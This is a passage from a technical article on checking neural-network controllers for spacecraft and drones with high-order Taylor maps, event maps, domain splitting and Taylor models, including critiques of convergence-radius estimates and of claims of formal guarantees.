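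The critical delays have the same limitation. A loop with a delay just below the critical value is stable for small enough deviations, but a gust could push the state outside the region where the linear equation is a good approximation.

### Along a manoeuvre

The eigenvalue test does not work for a vehicle following a planned trajectory. Deviations from the trajectory still obey δ' = A(t)δ to first order, but A(t) changes with time, and its eigenvalues at each instant do not determine whether deviations grow. In a two-variable counterexample by Markus and Yamabe, both eigenvalues have real part −0.25 at every instant, yet some deviations grow like e^(t/2) because the matrix keeps rotating them into a direction in which they grow.

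Izzo and colleagues therefore expanded the flow itself. For a 4 m manoeuvre, they computed a seventh-order Taylor map, which shows whether nearby trajectories converge and includes effects that a linear analysis misses. The journal abstract presents this as the more original half of the work. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously used differential algebra for a high-order analysis of motion stability in any nonlinear system.

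They used the ratio test to estimate that, at the end of this manoeuvre, the polynomials can be trusted to a distance of about 0.1. For a power series with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, if the ratio |cₖ/cₖ₊₁| approaches a limit as k grows, that limit is the convergence radius.

They also tried the map on a start with a perturbation of 0.1 in every state, and it broke down near t = 2 s. This is consistent with the estimated radius of about 0.1, because perturbing all five states by 0.1 gives a deviation of length 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, which is well outside the ball. The estimate is easy to misread as allowing every state to be off by 0.1 at once. The radius also combines positions, speeds and angles, so measuring the tilt in degrees instead of radians would change it.

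### Can seven orders reveal the convergence radius?

The one-neuron loop can be used to check the ratio test because its true convergence radius can be computed. At t = 1 the flow has coefficients 0.3679, 0.1060, 0.02176 and 0.00263 at orders 1, 3, 5 and 7. The even-order coefficients are zero, so the radius is estimated by dividing each listed coefficient by the next and taking the square root, which gives 1.86, 2.21 and 2.88.

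The true radius is about 1.74. All three estimates are too large, and they get worse as the order increases. This happens because four complex starting states, all about 1.74 from zero but in different directions, reach a singularity of tanh at t = 1. Their contributions to the coefficients alternately reinforce and cancel one another, so the limit of the ratios used in the ratio test does not exist in this example.

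One scalar example cannot show that the quadcopter's radius was also too large. But Origer and colleagues had similar trouble in their later work on spacecraft and drones. The ratio test oscillated so much at low orders that they found it hard to estimate a radius reliably, and they switched to a different criterion.

Even an exact convergence radius would describe only the polynomial, not the controller. In the one-neuron loop, a trajectory that starts at 1.8 is outside the radius at t = 1, but it is in the region of attraction and still goes to zero. The quadcopter map's failure near t = 2 s is therefore not evidence that the network lost control of the vehicle. Starting inside the radius guarantees only that the infinite series converges, and the error of the series truncated at order seven may still be large.

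### Exchanging the limits

Stability concerns a system's behaviour over all future time. Over a finite flight, every trajectory of a smooth system is stable in a weak sense, because small enough initial deviations stay small until the end. To infer stability over all future time from a Taylor map, Izzo and colleagues state an "if and only if" condition that involves a double limit, with the polynomial order and the time both going to infinity. The result can depend on which limit one takes first.

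The equation x' = −x + x³ shows this exactly, because its flow has a formula:

x(t) = x₀e^(−t) / √(1 − x₀²(1 − e^(−2t))).

A trajectory that starts at 1 stays at 1. At any fixed time, the full Taylor series around zero converges to 1 at x₀ = 1. But each coefficient contains the factor e^(−t) and decays to zero, so if the map is truncated at a fixed order, its value at this starting point tends to 0 as time increases. The result therefore depends on whether the order or time goes to infinity first.

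The effect appears as early as t = 5, where the seventh-order map puts the trajectory at 0.015 instead of 1. Getting even halfway to the correct value would require an order of roughly 10,000.

This is also why a trajectory that starts at 2 eventually goes to zero under the one-neuron loop's Taylor map of any fixed order, although the real trajectory escapes.

The limits can be exchanged if a single choice of order can make the truncation error small at all times. No finite table of coefficients can establish this, because the condition concerns every order and every time. The seventh-order map of one 4 m flight therefore can't establish it either, though it is good evidence about the behaviour of small deviations during that flight.

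### What became of the "formal guarantees"?

In the abstract of the first version, Izzo and colleagues promised a method to obtain "formal guarantees on the behaviour" of neural control systems.

The journal abstract is more modest and no longer uses the word "guarantee". In it, Izzo and colleagues write that the main methods of stability theory apply to networks, and they offer differential algebra as a way to study the robustness of a planned trajectory. The change was still incomplete in the April 2019 revision, where the conclusion contains the phrase "formal stability guarantees".

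The word "formal" is defensible for hover because the eigenvalue test is a theorem. The only gap is rounding error in computing the eigenvalues, which matters little unless one of them lies very close to the imaginary axis. The word is not defensible for the manoeuvre, where the study offers a truncated polynomial and an estimated radius, neither of which is a guarantee.

The stronger wording still appears in *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (2026), which credits earlier research with showing that "stability guarantees can be established" for G&CNETs and calls this a foundation for using them in safety-critical applications. An engineer relying on this claim should check whether the guarantee covers a region of known size or only an unspecified neighbourhood of one equilibrium.

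## How is the state predicted at an event whose time is unknown?

The asteroid requirement quoted at the start limits a lander's speed at an altitude of 1 km. A Taylor map of the flow gives the state at a chosen time, but the time when a lander will reach 1 km isn't known in advance because it depends on where the lander started and how heavy it is. Origer and colleagues point out that expanding the flow helps only if the analyst is interested in a specific time, or if the system settles at an equilibrium, so that any late enough time will do. Neither condition holds for a lander passing through 1 km.

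The problem appears in the simple case of a lander that starts 8 m above the altitude we want to check, descending at 5 m/s, and brakes at a constant 1 m/s². After t seconds its height above that altitude is h = 8 − 5t + t²/2 and its descent speed is w = 5 − t, so it crosses the altitude at t = 2 s, descending at 3 m/s.

If the lander starts δ metres higher, its speed at t = 2 s is still 3 m/s for any δ, so a fixed-time map shows no spread in speed. But a lander that starts 1 m higher brakes for longer and crosses at 2.65 m/s, while one that starts 1 m lower crosses at 3.32 m/s. If the speed limit at the crossing were 3.3 m/s, the fixed-time check would miss the lower lander's violation.

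### Building the event map

The state can be predicted with an event map, which is the function from a starting state to the state when a specified condition is met. Its Taylor coefficients are called event transition tensors. The example uses constant braking in place of a network so that the flow has a short formula. With a real network, the first polynomial would come from differential algebra or the variational equations, and the remaining steps would be the same.

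First, expand the flow in time as well as in the starting state. Writing t = 2 + τ, where τ is the change in the crossing time, gives

h = δ − 3τ + τ²/2, w = 3 − τ.

Second, impose the event condition. The crossing happens when h = 0, so

δ − 3τ + τ²/2 = 0.

Third, solve this for τ as a polynomial in δ, which is the step known as map inversion. Move the linear term to the other side, so that τ = δ/3 + τ²/6, and substitute repeatedly. Ignoring τ² gives τ = δ/3. Putting that into the right-hand side gives δ/3 + δ²/54, and another round gives

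τ = δ/3 + δ²/54 + δ³/486 + …

Each round makes one more order correct. Fourth, substitute the result back into the flow:

w = 3 − δ/3 − δ²/54 − δ³/486 − …

The expression for the speed at the crossing no longer contains time and depends only on the initial state. For δ = 1, the third-order polynomial gives 2.6461 m/s, and the exact value is √7 ≈ 2.6458 m/s.

In general, let e(x) be a function that is zero on the event surface, let g be the closed loop's rate of change x' at the reference crossing, and let Φ be the state transition matrix there. To first order,

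τ = −(∇e · Φδ) / (∇e · g),

and the state at the event changes by Φδ + gτ. The first term is the ordinary fixed-time deviation. The second moves the state along the trajectory until it meets the surface again.

An integrator does not normally differentiate with respect to its own stopping time, so the heyoka tutorial *Map inversion and event sensitivities* rescales time. If T is the duration of the flight, the equation dx/ds = T·x' runs from s = 0 to s = 1 for every flight, and T becomes an ordinary parameter. The tutorial also adds a variable that tracks e along the trajectory, expands everything to fourth order, and inverts the polynomial for e to find T.

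In its example, a particle falls and hits a sphere after 5.494 time units. Random changes of up to 0.01 in each of the four starting coordinates delayed the impact by 0.0845. The linear formula was about 1 per cent too low, while the fourth-order map agreed with a full simulation to about one part in 16 million. The test covers one small perturbation of a smooth problem, so it mainly confirms that the algebra and the code are right.

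### Crossing and grazing

The third step divides by 3, the speed at which the lander crosses the altitude. In general it divides by ∇e · g, the rate at which the event function changes as the reference trajectory reaches the surface. If that rate is not zero, the implicit function theorem guarantees that each sufficiently small change in the start gives one trigger time, which varies smoothly with the change. If the rate is zero, the trajectory only grazes the surface, so a small change could produce two crossings or none, and no polynomial in δ can describe the trigger time. heyoka's code stops with an error when the determinant of the linear part, which here equals this rate, is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ in magnitude.

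That check only catches a reference trajectory that grazes almost exactly, but the event map can be wrong even when the reference is further from grazing. The toy lander's exact crossing speed is √(9 − 2δ), which falls to zero at δ = 4.5. A lander that starts 5 m higher (δ = 5) stops half a metre above the altitude and never reaches it, yet the third-order event map predicts a gentle crossing at 0.61 m/s.

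The convergence radius of this series is 4.5 m, the distance to the grazing trajectory. The flow has no such limit because it is an exact polynomial in δ and t. An event map can therefore have a much smaller region of validity than the flow it comes from, so a radius estimated for the flow should not be used for the event map.

This is a problem for landings, because a good touchdown is slow. If the reference lander crossed at 0.1 m/s instead of 3 m/s with the same braking, the radius would shrink to 5 mm. A feedback controller would probably reduce this sensitivity by braking less for landers that start too high, but the event map still becomes less trustworthy as a trajectory gets closer to grazing. It is much easier to check the speed at 1 km, where the spacecraft is still moving at several metres per second.

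The inversion makes the map describe the crossing nearest to the reference one. Over an irregular asteroid, a neighbouring trajectory might cross the 1 km surface earlier, above a ridge, and the map would still give the state at the later crossing.

### From starting errors to averages

A requirement such as "in at least 95 per cent of scenarios" needs a probability distribution for the starting states. An event map helps because it is a polynomial, and the average of a polynomial can be computed term by term. For example, the average of 3 − δ/3 − δ²/54 − δ³/486 is the same polynomial with δ, δ² and δ³ replaced by their averages, called the moments of δ.

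Suppose δ is uniform between −1 and 1 m. The odd moments are zero by symmetry, and the average of δ² is 1/3, so the mean crossing speed is 3 − 1/162, or 2.994 m/s. This is slightly below the reference speed because the map is curved; a linear map would give exactly 3 m/s. Averaging the square of the polynomial and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, and a standard deviation of 0.193 m/s. Both figures agree with the exact ones to three decimal places.

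For other distributions, Acciarini and colleagues take the moments from the moment generating function, which is the average of e^(sδ) as a function of s. Its kth derivative at s = 0 is the average of δᵏ. For a uniform distribution from a to b this gives

(bᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ⁺¹) / ((b − a)(k + 1)),

and for independent starting errors the moments multiply. Analysts can compute these numbers once and reuse them for any system. One detail is easy to get wrong: the variance needs the product of two polynomials, and ordinary truncated arithmetic would discard the product's higher terms. They have to be kept.

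Earlier work along these lines mostly assumed normally distributed starting errors. Dropping that assumption is useful in practice because it allows distributions that fit entirely inside the convergence radius, such as a suitably narrow uniform one. The tails of a normal distribution extend beyond any such radius. With a normal δ, some toy landers would start more than 4.5 m too high and never arrive, so the mean crossing speed over all landers would be undefined.

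Acciarini and colleagues tested the method on a satellite with an uncertain starting position and an uncertain gravitational parameter. After one orbit, a fourth-order map reproduced the first three moments of 10 million simulations with relative errors below 1 per cent, while a first-order map gave a visibly wrong covariance. This is good evidence that the method predicts averages accurately, but the test did not include a neural network.

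### Three tasks in 2024

A few earlier papers had studied neural networks whose stopping time is not known in advance. *Learning Neural Event Functions for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) made the stopping condition a trainable function and differentiated through it to fit models of systems with sudden changes, such as collisions. Origer and colleagues instead used high-order expansions at an event to study controllers that had already been trained.

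Each of the three tasks uses a G&CNET with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The first network steers a spacecraft from the asteroid belt towards a planet, and the event is arrival at the planet's sphere of influence, 924,000 km from its centre, after about 4.6 years of low thrust. The second lands a spacecraft on the asteroid Psyche, and the event is reaching an altitude of 1 km. The third flies a racing drone with 16 state variables towards a square gate, and the event is crossing the gate's plane.

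Psyche's irregular shape has no simple formula, so Origer and colleagues trained a second network, with only 56 parameters, to be zero at 1 km altitude, positive above and negative below. This network is smooth, so the inversion works as before. However, the map then predicts the state where the network's output is zero, which may not be exactly at 1 km. The requirement's altitude tolerance of ±5 m is meant to cover the difference.

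They expanded the spacecraft problems to order 8 and the drone to order 7, and estimated how far each starting state could vary before the series stopped converging. Because the ratio test oscillated, they used the Cauchy–Hadamard theorem. In one variable, with coefficients aₖ, it defines the radius R by

1/R = lim sup |aₖ|^(1/k),

where lim sup is the largest value that the sequence keeps returning to as k grows. With finitely many orders, one uses the last available coefficients instead. For the interplanetary transfer, this gave about 7.5 million km for the starting position along one axis.

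Origer and colleagues warn that each of these "confidence bounds" applies to one state while all the others keep their planned values. The bounds therefore can't be combined into a box of safe initial states. For example, the series of 1/(1 − x − y) converges for x up to 1 when y = 0, and for y up to 1 when x = 0, but it diverges at x = y = 0.6.

Truncation can also make the estimate too large. The toy lander's eighth-order coefficient gives an estimated radius of 6.7 m, when the true radius is 4.5 m. At order 100 the estimate is still 4.8 m. The ratio test is more accurate on this series, giving 5.5 m from orders 7 and 8, so neither formula reliably gives the smaller estimate. Acciarini and colleagues recommend Cauchy–Hadamard for orbital problems. They treat starting inside the estimated radius as necessary for using the polynomial, and check the truncation error separately.

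For comparison, Origer and colleagues perturbed each state at random 10,000 times and found the largest range within which every simulation succeeded. Success meant reaching the sphere of influence, reaching 1 km above Psyche at no more than 15 m/s, or passing through the gate. In every case this range was wider than the Cauchy–Hadamard estimate. They argue that it must be, because the series converges to the function it approximates, which is undefined once the vehicle misses the event.

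The argument is only partly right. It applies to the true radius, but the toy lander's estimated radius extends well past the point where landers stop reaching the surface. It also covers only reaching the surface, and two of the tasks required more than that for success. A drone that crosses the plane a metre outside the gate fails, yet its event map is still valid. In the toy example with a limit of 3.3 m/s, landers fail once they start 0.95 m too low, far inside the 4.5 m radius. So the ordering that Origer and colleagues observed is reassuring about their three controllers, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

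### Where does the 98 per cent come from?

The asteroid requirement allowed an uncertainty of 5 per cent in mass, which Origer and colleagues modelled as a uniform distribution from 335 to 370 kg. They passed its moments through the event map to obtain the mean and covariance of the three velocity components at 1 km. They then assumed that the velocity is normally distributed, drew samples from that distribution, and found that 98 per cent were no faster than 15 m/s, compared with the required 95 per cent.

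The result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. The landers' mean velocity has a magnitude of about 10.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of about 2 m/s along its direction, so the limit is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that about 84 per cent of landers meet the limit. The mean and covariance alone, even if exact, therefore do not show that the requirement is met.

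The true figure is probably higher than 98 per cent, because the 2 per cent of failures seem to come from the tails of the assumed normal distribution. Mass was the only uncertain quantity, and its distribution has no tails. If velocity varied linearly with mass, the speeds would be spread evenly between roughly 7 and 14 m/s, and every landing would meet the limit. In the simulations, all 10,000 random perturbations met the limit over a range of masses wider than ±5 per cent.

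The errors from assuming a normal distribution are acceptable when they are on the cautious side, but they aren't always. The results below are for the toy lander, with δ uniform between −1 and 1 m.

| Speed limit | Landers within the limit | Estimate from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 m/s | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| 3.2 m/s | 81.0% | 85.7% |

A test that assumed a normal distribution would wrongly fail a controller that must meet the first limit in 95 per cent of cases, and wrongly pass one that must meet the second in 85 per cent.

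Origer and colleagues acknowledge that there are better options. The simplest is to evaluate the polynomial at many masses, which takes almost no time and needs no assumption about the velocities. Another is to compute higher moments. Michelotti, Burnett and Topputo do this for spacecraft without neural controllers in *Analytical Confidence Boundaries for Non-Gaussian Uncertainty in Perturbed Spacecraft Dynamics* (2026). From Taylor maps of the trajectories, they extract skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails. They use these to bend the usual ellipsoid of likely positions into a banana shape, because near the Moon or a small asteroid a normal starting error soon becomes too distorted for a mean and covariance to describe. Their boundaries came close to those from simulation in both settings. They recommend the method for distributions with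 a single peak, so it still assumes a shape, though a more flexible one than the normal distribution.

### A comet and a gate

The fuller treatment is *High-order expansion of neural ordinary differential equation flows* by Izzo, Origer and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in December 2025. It is the published version of the racing-drone study with the six-variable expansion. The paper uses the rescaling, inversion and substitution described above, mostly to determine directly whether requirements are met, with expansions of order 4 instead of 7 or 8.

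A spacecraft landing on a comet was required to have a speed below 0.5 m/s in 99 per cent of cases. Izzo and colleagues found that its speed was below 0.23 m/s in 99.76 per cent. The racing drone crossed the gate's plane within 10 cm of the centre in 98.1 per cent of cases. Both figures rest on the assumption that starting errors are uniformly distributed.

Most of the comet landings were slower than half the permitted speed, so a polynomial error of a few centimetres per second would not change the conclusion. For the drone, the result is the distance itself, and an error of a centimetre or two could noticeably change the percentage because many crossings are presumably near the 10 cm circle.

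Rare failures are also harder to predict than averages. They tend to come from initial states at the edge of the assumed range, where the polynomial is least accurate. The toy landers that exceed 3.3 m/s all start in the lowest 6 cm of a 2 m range. An error in such a strip could change the failure rate a great deal while barely affecting the mean or the covariance. Origer and colleagues verified their method by comparing its covariance with that of 20,000 simulations, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that a predicted success rate near 100% is accurate.

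The predicted percentage of safe landings also depends on the assumed distribution of starting errors. Suppose the toy lander's altimeter has a bias, so that δ is uniform between −1.2 and 0.8 m instead of −1 and 1 m. With the same controller and event map, the share of landers within the 3.3 m/s limit falls from 97.2 to 87.3 per cent. A figure such as 99.76 per cent therefore describes a controller together with an assumption about its starting errors. That assumption has to come from sensor data, because no expansion of the dynamics can supply it. The event map does not depend on the distribution, so an engineer who learns of the bias can recompute the percentage without integrating another trajectory, as long as the new starts remain where the polynomial is accurate.

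### How strong is the agreement with simulation?

Izzo and colleagues answer doubts about truncation by pointing out that their Monte Carlo runs agreed with the expansions. This is some evidence, because a simulation of the full equations includes everything that the polynomial drops, and a serious error over much of the starting set would have shown up. However, agreement would also be expected for a fourth-order map on a small set of starting states.

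But if the only evidence for the polynomial is that it matched at the samples, the gap between samples that Origer and colleagues objected to in Monte Carlo testing remains. The polynomial makes unexpected behavior there less plausible, because the closed loop is smooth and the computed derivatives are accurate, but it doesn't rule it out.

A finite set of derivatives at one point cannot retain all the information needed for "rigorous system analysis and certification", so the published abstract overstates the evidence when it says the tensors do. Izzo and colleagues' own description of rigorous proof as an open challenge is more accurate.

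The event map's advantage over simulation is that it gives a formula. Estimating a failure rate of 0.24 per cent to within a tenth of its value takes about 42,000 simulations, but an engineer can evaluate a polynomial that many times in moments. The engineer can also differentiate the polynomial to find which starting error contributes most to the miss distance, or search it for the worst start in the assumed range and then simulate that start in full. A wrong prediction does little harm in this last use, because the simulation exposes it.

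A proof would also need two calculations over the entire set of starting states. The first would bound the truncation error, which can be done with Taylor models. The second would check that every trajectory reaches the surface and crosses it without being tangent to it, for instance by enclosing ∇e · g near the surface and showing that it is never zero. This check is easy for the toy lander with δ between −1 and 1 m, because the crossing speed is always at least 2.64 m/s.

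## How are large sets of starting states covered?

A Taylor map or event map is accurate only near its reference trajectory, and raising its order does not always help. *Propagation of large uncertainty sets in orbital dynamics by automatic domain splitting* (Wittig, Di Lizia and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a body on an elongated orbit around the Sun. The uncertainty in its starting position is about 1 per cent of its closest distance to the Sun along one direction and 8 per cent along the other. After 0.9 of a revolution, a sixth-order map still described the whole set to about one part in 10,000. After almost two revolutions, both that map and a 14th-order map were inaccurate.

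The automatic domain splitting algorithm divided the starting set into nine parts, each covered by its own polynomial of order 14. Together, the nine polynomials matched the true set as closely as the eye can tell.

### Why halving a domain helps

Within a distance r of the expansion point, Taylor's theorem bounds the error of an order-n polynomial by Crⁿ⁺¹, where C depends on the size of the function's derivative of order n + 1. Halving r divides this bound by 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 32 at order 4 and 1,024 at order 9.

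The actual error can fall by more or less than that. Take the function 1/(1 − x/2) for x from −1 to 1. Its fourth-order polynomial around 0 is

1 + x/2 + x²/4 + x³/8 + x⁴/16,

and the largest error is 1/48 in the left half, at x = −1, and 1/16 in the right half, at x = 1. If we expand the function afresh around −1/2 and 1/2, the largest error is 0.0003 in the left half and 0.008 in the right half. The left half improves by a factor of about 65 and the right half only by about 8, because the function blows up at x = 2. A uniform grid would therefore waste effort on the left, and it is better to split only where the error is still too large.

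### When to split, and along which variable

The algorithm first scales every variable to run from −1 to 1, so that a coefficient's magnitude is the most its term can contribute. It then adds up the absolute values of all coefficients of order i to get a size Sᵢ and fits an exponential curve A·e^(Bi) to the nonzero sizes. The curve's value at order n + 1 is the estimated truncation error. If it exceeds a tolerance, the algorithm splits the domain in two. Wittig and colleagues use all the orders instead of just the last because functions such as sine have many zero coefficients.

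To choose which variable to split, the algorithm takes each variable in turn, groups the terms by their power of that variable, fits a curve to the sizes of the groups and extrapolates it. It splits the variable with the largest extrapolated term. For 1/(1 − x/2) + 1/(1 − y/10), the terms shrink by a factor of 2 with each power of x and by a factor of 10 with each power of y, so the algorithm splits x. Splitting y would barely reduce the error.

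The splits happen during the integration. At the start no state has moved yet, so one polynomial describes the whole set exactly. The program integrates this polynomial until its estimated error reaches the tolerance, then replaces it with two and continues with each separately. In the orbit example, the splits clustered around the body's closest passages to the Sun, where the dynamics are most nonlinear.

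The method is now common in spaceflight research. *Single-Impulse Reachable Set in Arbitrary Dynamics Using Polynomials* (2025) applies it to a spacecraft that may fire its engine in any direction, and *A differential algebra based importance sampling method for impact probability computation* (2018) applies it to asteroids that may hit the Earth. Users normally set a maximum number of splits as well as the tolerance, as *Stable sets mapping with Taylor differential algebra with application to ballistic capture* (2023) explains. Without a maximum, a strongly nonlinear region could be split almost endlessly.

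### What a split cannot repair

A split made during the integration rewrites the existing polynomial around two new centres, without expanding the true flow again. Both new polynomials have exactly the same graph as the old one, so they keep any error it has already accumulated.

Wittig and colleagues measured the effect on the orbit example by comparing the final polynomials with direct integrations.

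| Tolerance | Final polynomials | Largest measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 12 | 3.3 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 55 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The researchers tried seven tolerances, and the measured error was 22 to 96 times the tolerance in every case, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ does not mean that the result is accurate to 10⁻⁶. They had expected the error to exceed the tolerance, because the tolerance only limits how much error builds up before the program reacts. They advise choosing the tolerance by trial for each application.

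Their main test was the asteroid Apophis, which passes close to the Earth in 2029. The encounter and the motion after it stretch some starting errors 40,000-fold by 2036. Starting from the uncertainties known in 2009, the program produced 2,497 subdomains in 28 hours, about as long as 2,000 ordinary simulations would take. Most subdomains reached the limit of 12 splits, which stopped many of them before the final date in 2038.

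The program split the semimajor axis, which sets the size of the orbit, about six times on average, and never split two of the six orbital variables. The subdomains that stopped early formed two bands, one around 2036 and one around 2037, the years when the asteroid might return. Measuring the starting state more precisely can evidently reduce splitting a great deal. By 2013, new observations had reduced the uncertainty in the semimajor axis by a factor of 240, and a single polynomial then covered the whole set until 2038.

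### Bounding a polynomial's range

Checking a requirement over a subdomain means bounding the range of a polynomial over a box. When all the variables are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, any product of their powers does too, so the polynomial differs from its constant term by at most the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients. This bound takes almost no time to compute and is always correct apart from rounding error.

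This bound is often too wide. For 1 + x − x², the sum is 2, so the bound runs from −1 to 3, while the true range is from −1 to 1.25. To reach 3, x would have to be 1 while x² was −1. This is the dependency problem again, between the terms of the polynomial. Splitting the interval [−1, 1] in half reduces the overestimate. With s as the rescaled variable, the polynomial becomes 1/4 + s − s²/4 on the left half and 5/4 − s²/4 on the right, and the upper bound is 1.5 on both.

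Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, explains that the excess width of such simple bounds shrinks with the square of the box's width, whatever the order of the polynomial. This is good enough where the linear terms dominate, because the range there shrinks only in proportion to the box's width. Near a maximum or minimum, the range also shrinks with the square of the width, so the bound can stay several times too wide however small the box is. This is a problem for safety analysis because the worst case may well be at a maximum.

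One tighter method rewrites the polynomial in Bernstein form. It rescales x to a variable t between 0 and 1 and expresses the polynomial in the functions (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t², or their counterparts at higher degree. These functions are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial is a weighted average of its Bernstein coefficients and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. For 1 + x − x² the coefficients are −1, 2 and 1. The lower bound of −1 is exact, and the upper bound falls from 3 to 2.

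Bernstein bounds can still be loose at high degree. *The Bernstein Algorithm* (Garloff, 1993) gives a tenth-degree polynomial whose minimum is −1 and whose Bernstein bound is −9, and shows that each halving of the domain shrinks the gap by a factor of about four. The number of coefficients is a bigger obstacle because, as Narkawicz and colleagues point out in *Bounding the Range of a Rational Function over a Box*, it grows exponentially with the number of variables. At order 4 in six variables, the full Bernstein form has 15,625 coefficients, compared with 210 in the ordinary form. Narkawicz and colleagues use a method that avoids computing all the Bernstein coefficients.

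Another approach uses the linear terms to locate the minimum. If x has a large positive coefficient and the other terms are small, the minimum must lie near the lower end of x's range, so the program can discard the rest of that range and bound the polynomial again on the smaller box. *Range Bounding with Taylor Models for Global Optimization* (Makino and Berz, 2005) combined this with a similar technique for quadratic terms. The combined method found the minimum of 1 + x⁵ − x⁴ between 0 and 1 in 17 steps, compared with 12,471 for plain interval arithmetic.

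All these methods bound the polynomial. None of them says anything about how far the polynomial is from the function it approximates.

### A rendezvous in orbit

Evans and Armellin combined domain splitting with range bounds to assess two neural controllers. For each subdomain, they built an event map, bounded its range by summing absolute coefficients, and widened the bound by the extrapolated truncation error. They then compared the widened bound with a limit and marked the whole subdomain as safe or unsafe.

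The first controller steers a spacecraft to a target a few hundred metres away, in a plane. The dynamics are the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, the standard linear model of motion relative to a craft in a circular orbit. The network has five hidden layers of 32 sine units. It reads two position and two velocity components and returns the thrust direction, and Evans and Armellin trained it on 10 million samples from time-optimal trajectories. The event is the closest approach to the target, and the requirement is

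½(d²/5² + v²/0.01²) ≤ 1,

where d is the remaining distance in metres and v the remaining speed in metres per second. A miss of 5 m at 0.01 m/s just passes. So does a miss of 7 m at zero speed, because the formula lets one error make up for the other.

The starting position varied by up to 55 m in one direction and 150 m in the other, and the polynomials were fourth-order. The algorithm produced 35 subdomains and rejected five, where the bound on the left-hand side reached up to 2.33. The accepted subdomains covered 92.2 per cent of the area of starting positions, which is not a probability of success. A rejected subdomain may also be harmless, since the bound could be too wide.

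### A flight to Mars

The second controller flies a spacecraft from the Earth to Mars in about 1,114 days. Its network is twice as wide and takes seven inputs for position, velocity and mass. The event is entry into Mars's sphere of influence, 577,000 km from the planet, and the requirement limits the speed relative to Mars at that moment. Although the assessment itself does not use sampling, Evans and Armellin set this limit by simulating 10,000 random optimal trajectories, taking the highest arrival speed, 296 m/s, and adding 10 per cent.

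Evans and Armellin varied the starting position by up to 125,000 km in x and y and 25,000 km in z, which produced 478 subdomains. The bounds stayed within the limit for errors towards −x and +y, but exceeded it by increasing amounts towards +x and −y. They report that even an infinitesimal error in those directions puts the spacecraft in an unsafe subdomain.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. The planned start is at the centre of the region, so halving puts it on the border between subdomains. The method rejects a whole subdomain if the bound for any part of it is too high. On average, each subdomain covers an area of the x–y plane at least as large as a square 11,000 km wide, so the excessive speeds could come from starts thousands of kilometres from the planned one. Arrival speed varies continuously with the start, so a tiny error can break the speed limit only if the planned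 trajectory already arrives at that limit. Evans and Armellin's broader conclusion that this controller may need retraining rests on the large rejected area and is more convincing.

In both studies, only the starting position varied. The starting velocity kept its planned value, as did the mass in the Mars transfer. Even ignoring orbital effects, an uncorrected velocity error of 1 cm/s would change the position by roughly 120 m over the 3.3 hours of the rendezvous, a distance comparable to the position errors the study covers. Including velocity would double the number of variables, from two to four in the rendezvous and from three to six in the transfer, and each new variable that needs splitting would multiply the number of subdomains.

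### Is the bound rigorous?

According to the abstract, polynomial bounding allows the event values to be "rigorously constrained". This is true only of the step that bounds the polynomial's range by the sum of its absolute coefficients. The truncation error added to that bound is an extrapolation.

The function 1/(1 − x/2) is an ideal case for the extrapolation. Its coefficients up to order 4 are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the exponential fits them perfectly and correctly predicts 1/32 at order 5. However, the true error at x = 1 is 1/16, twice as large, because the remainder also contains all the terms above the fifth order. Summing the fitted curve over all orders above 4 would correct this and would be a sensible improvement to the method.

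Such a correction does not help if we add x⁹ to the function. The fourth-order polynomial and the estimate of 1/32 stay the same, but the error at x = 1 is now 1.0625, which is 34 times the estimate. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would accept this polynomial without splitting.

Evans and Armellin argue that their estimate is an upper bound because they measure the size of each order by the sum of its absolute coefficients, the most cautious of the usual measures. But this measure is cautious only about the orders they computed, while the error comes from the orders they left out. They also fit the sizes with a least-squares curve, which can lie below some of them.

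The integration adds a further gap because Evans and Armellin use an ordinary Runge–Kutta method, which keeps its error small but does not enclose it. Wittig and colleagues used the same type of integrator and made this distinction clear. An earlier attempt to follow Apophis with a verified integrator, which encloses every error, got only a little way past the 2029 encounter.

The estimates may still be good in practice, because a closed loop made of smooth functions probably seldom combines small low-order terms with a large ninth-order one. Expanding the function itself around a new centre, instead of rewriting the old polynomial, also gives a partial check. For the function with x⁹ added, a new expansion on the right half has sizes of 1.34, 0.46, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.26. The sizes stop shrinking, which is a clear warning. Evans and Armellin describe computing new polynomials around each new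 centre, so their procedure should catch many such cases. However, they report no comparison of their error estimates with direct integration.

Even when the polynomials' error is only estimated, the method has an advantage over random testing because the polynomials describe every starting state in a subdomain. A thin strip of failures that a thousand simulations could miss will raise the bound, provided the polynomial is accurate there. Engineers can then simulate a few starting states from a rejected subdomain, which will often settle whether the controller fails there or the bound was too wide. If it fails, those states can be used in the next round of training. An accepted subdomain is harder to confirm, because no number of successful simulations can replace a proven bound on the error.

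## When does a Taylor expansion become a proof?

A Taylor expansion becomes a proof once it carries an interval that provably contains everything the expansion leaves out. Extrapolating from the computed terms, as domain splitting does, cannot supply such an interval. A Taylor model includes one by definition. It consists of a polynomial p, a remainder interval I and a domain D, and it encloses a function f if

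f(x) − p(x) ∈ I for every x in D.

Whether a polynomial and an error interval form a valid Taylor model depends on the domain. The polynomial x − x³/3 with the interval [−1/240, 1/240] is a Taylor model of tanh for x from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 1 the polynomial is wrong by 0.095, more than twenty times the maximum error in the interval, so the same pair does not give a valid bound on any domain that includes 1.

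Neumaier traces Taylor arithmetic with error bounds to Oscar Lanford, who used it around 1980 in a computer-assisted proof about chaotic systems. Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer published the details for two variables in 1984. Berz and Makino developed their own version in the 1990s, called it the Taylor model and built it into COSY INFINITY.

### From ±1.424 to ±0.425

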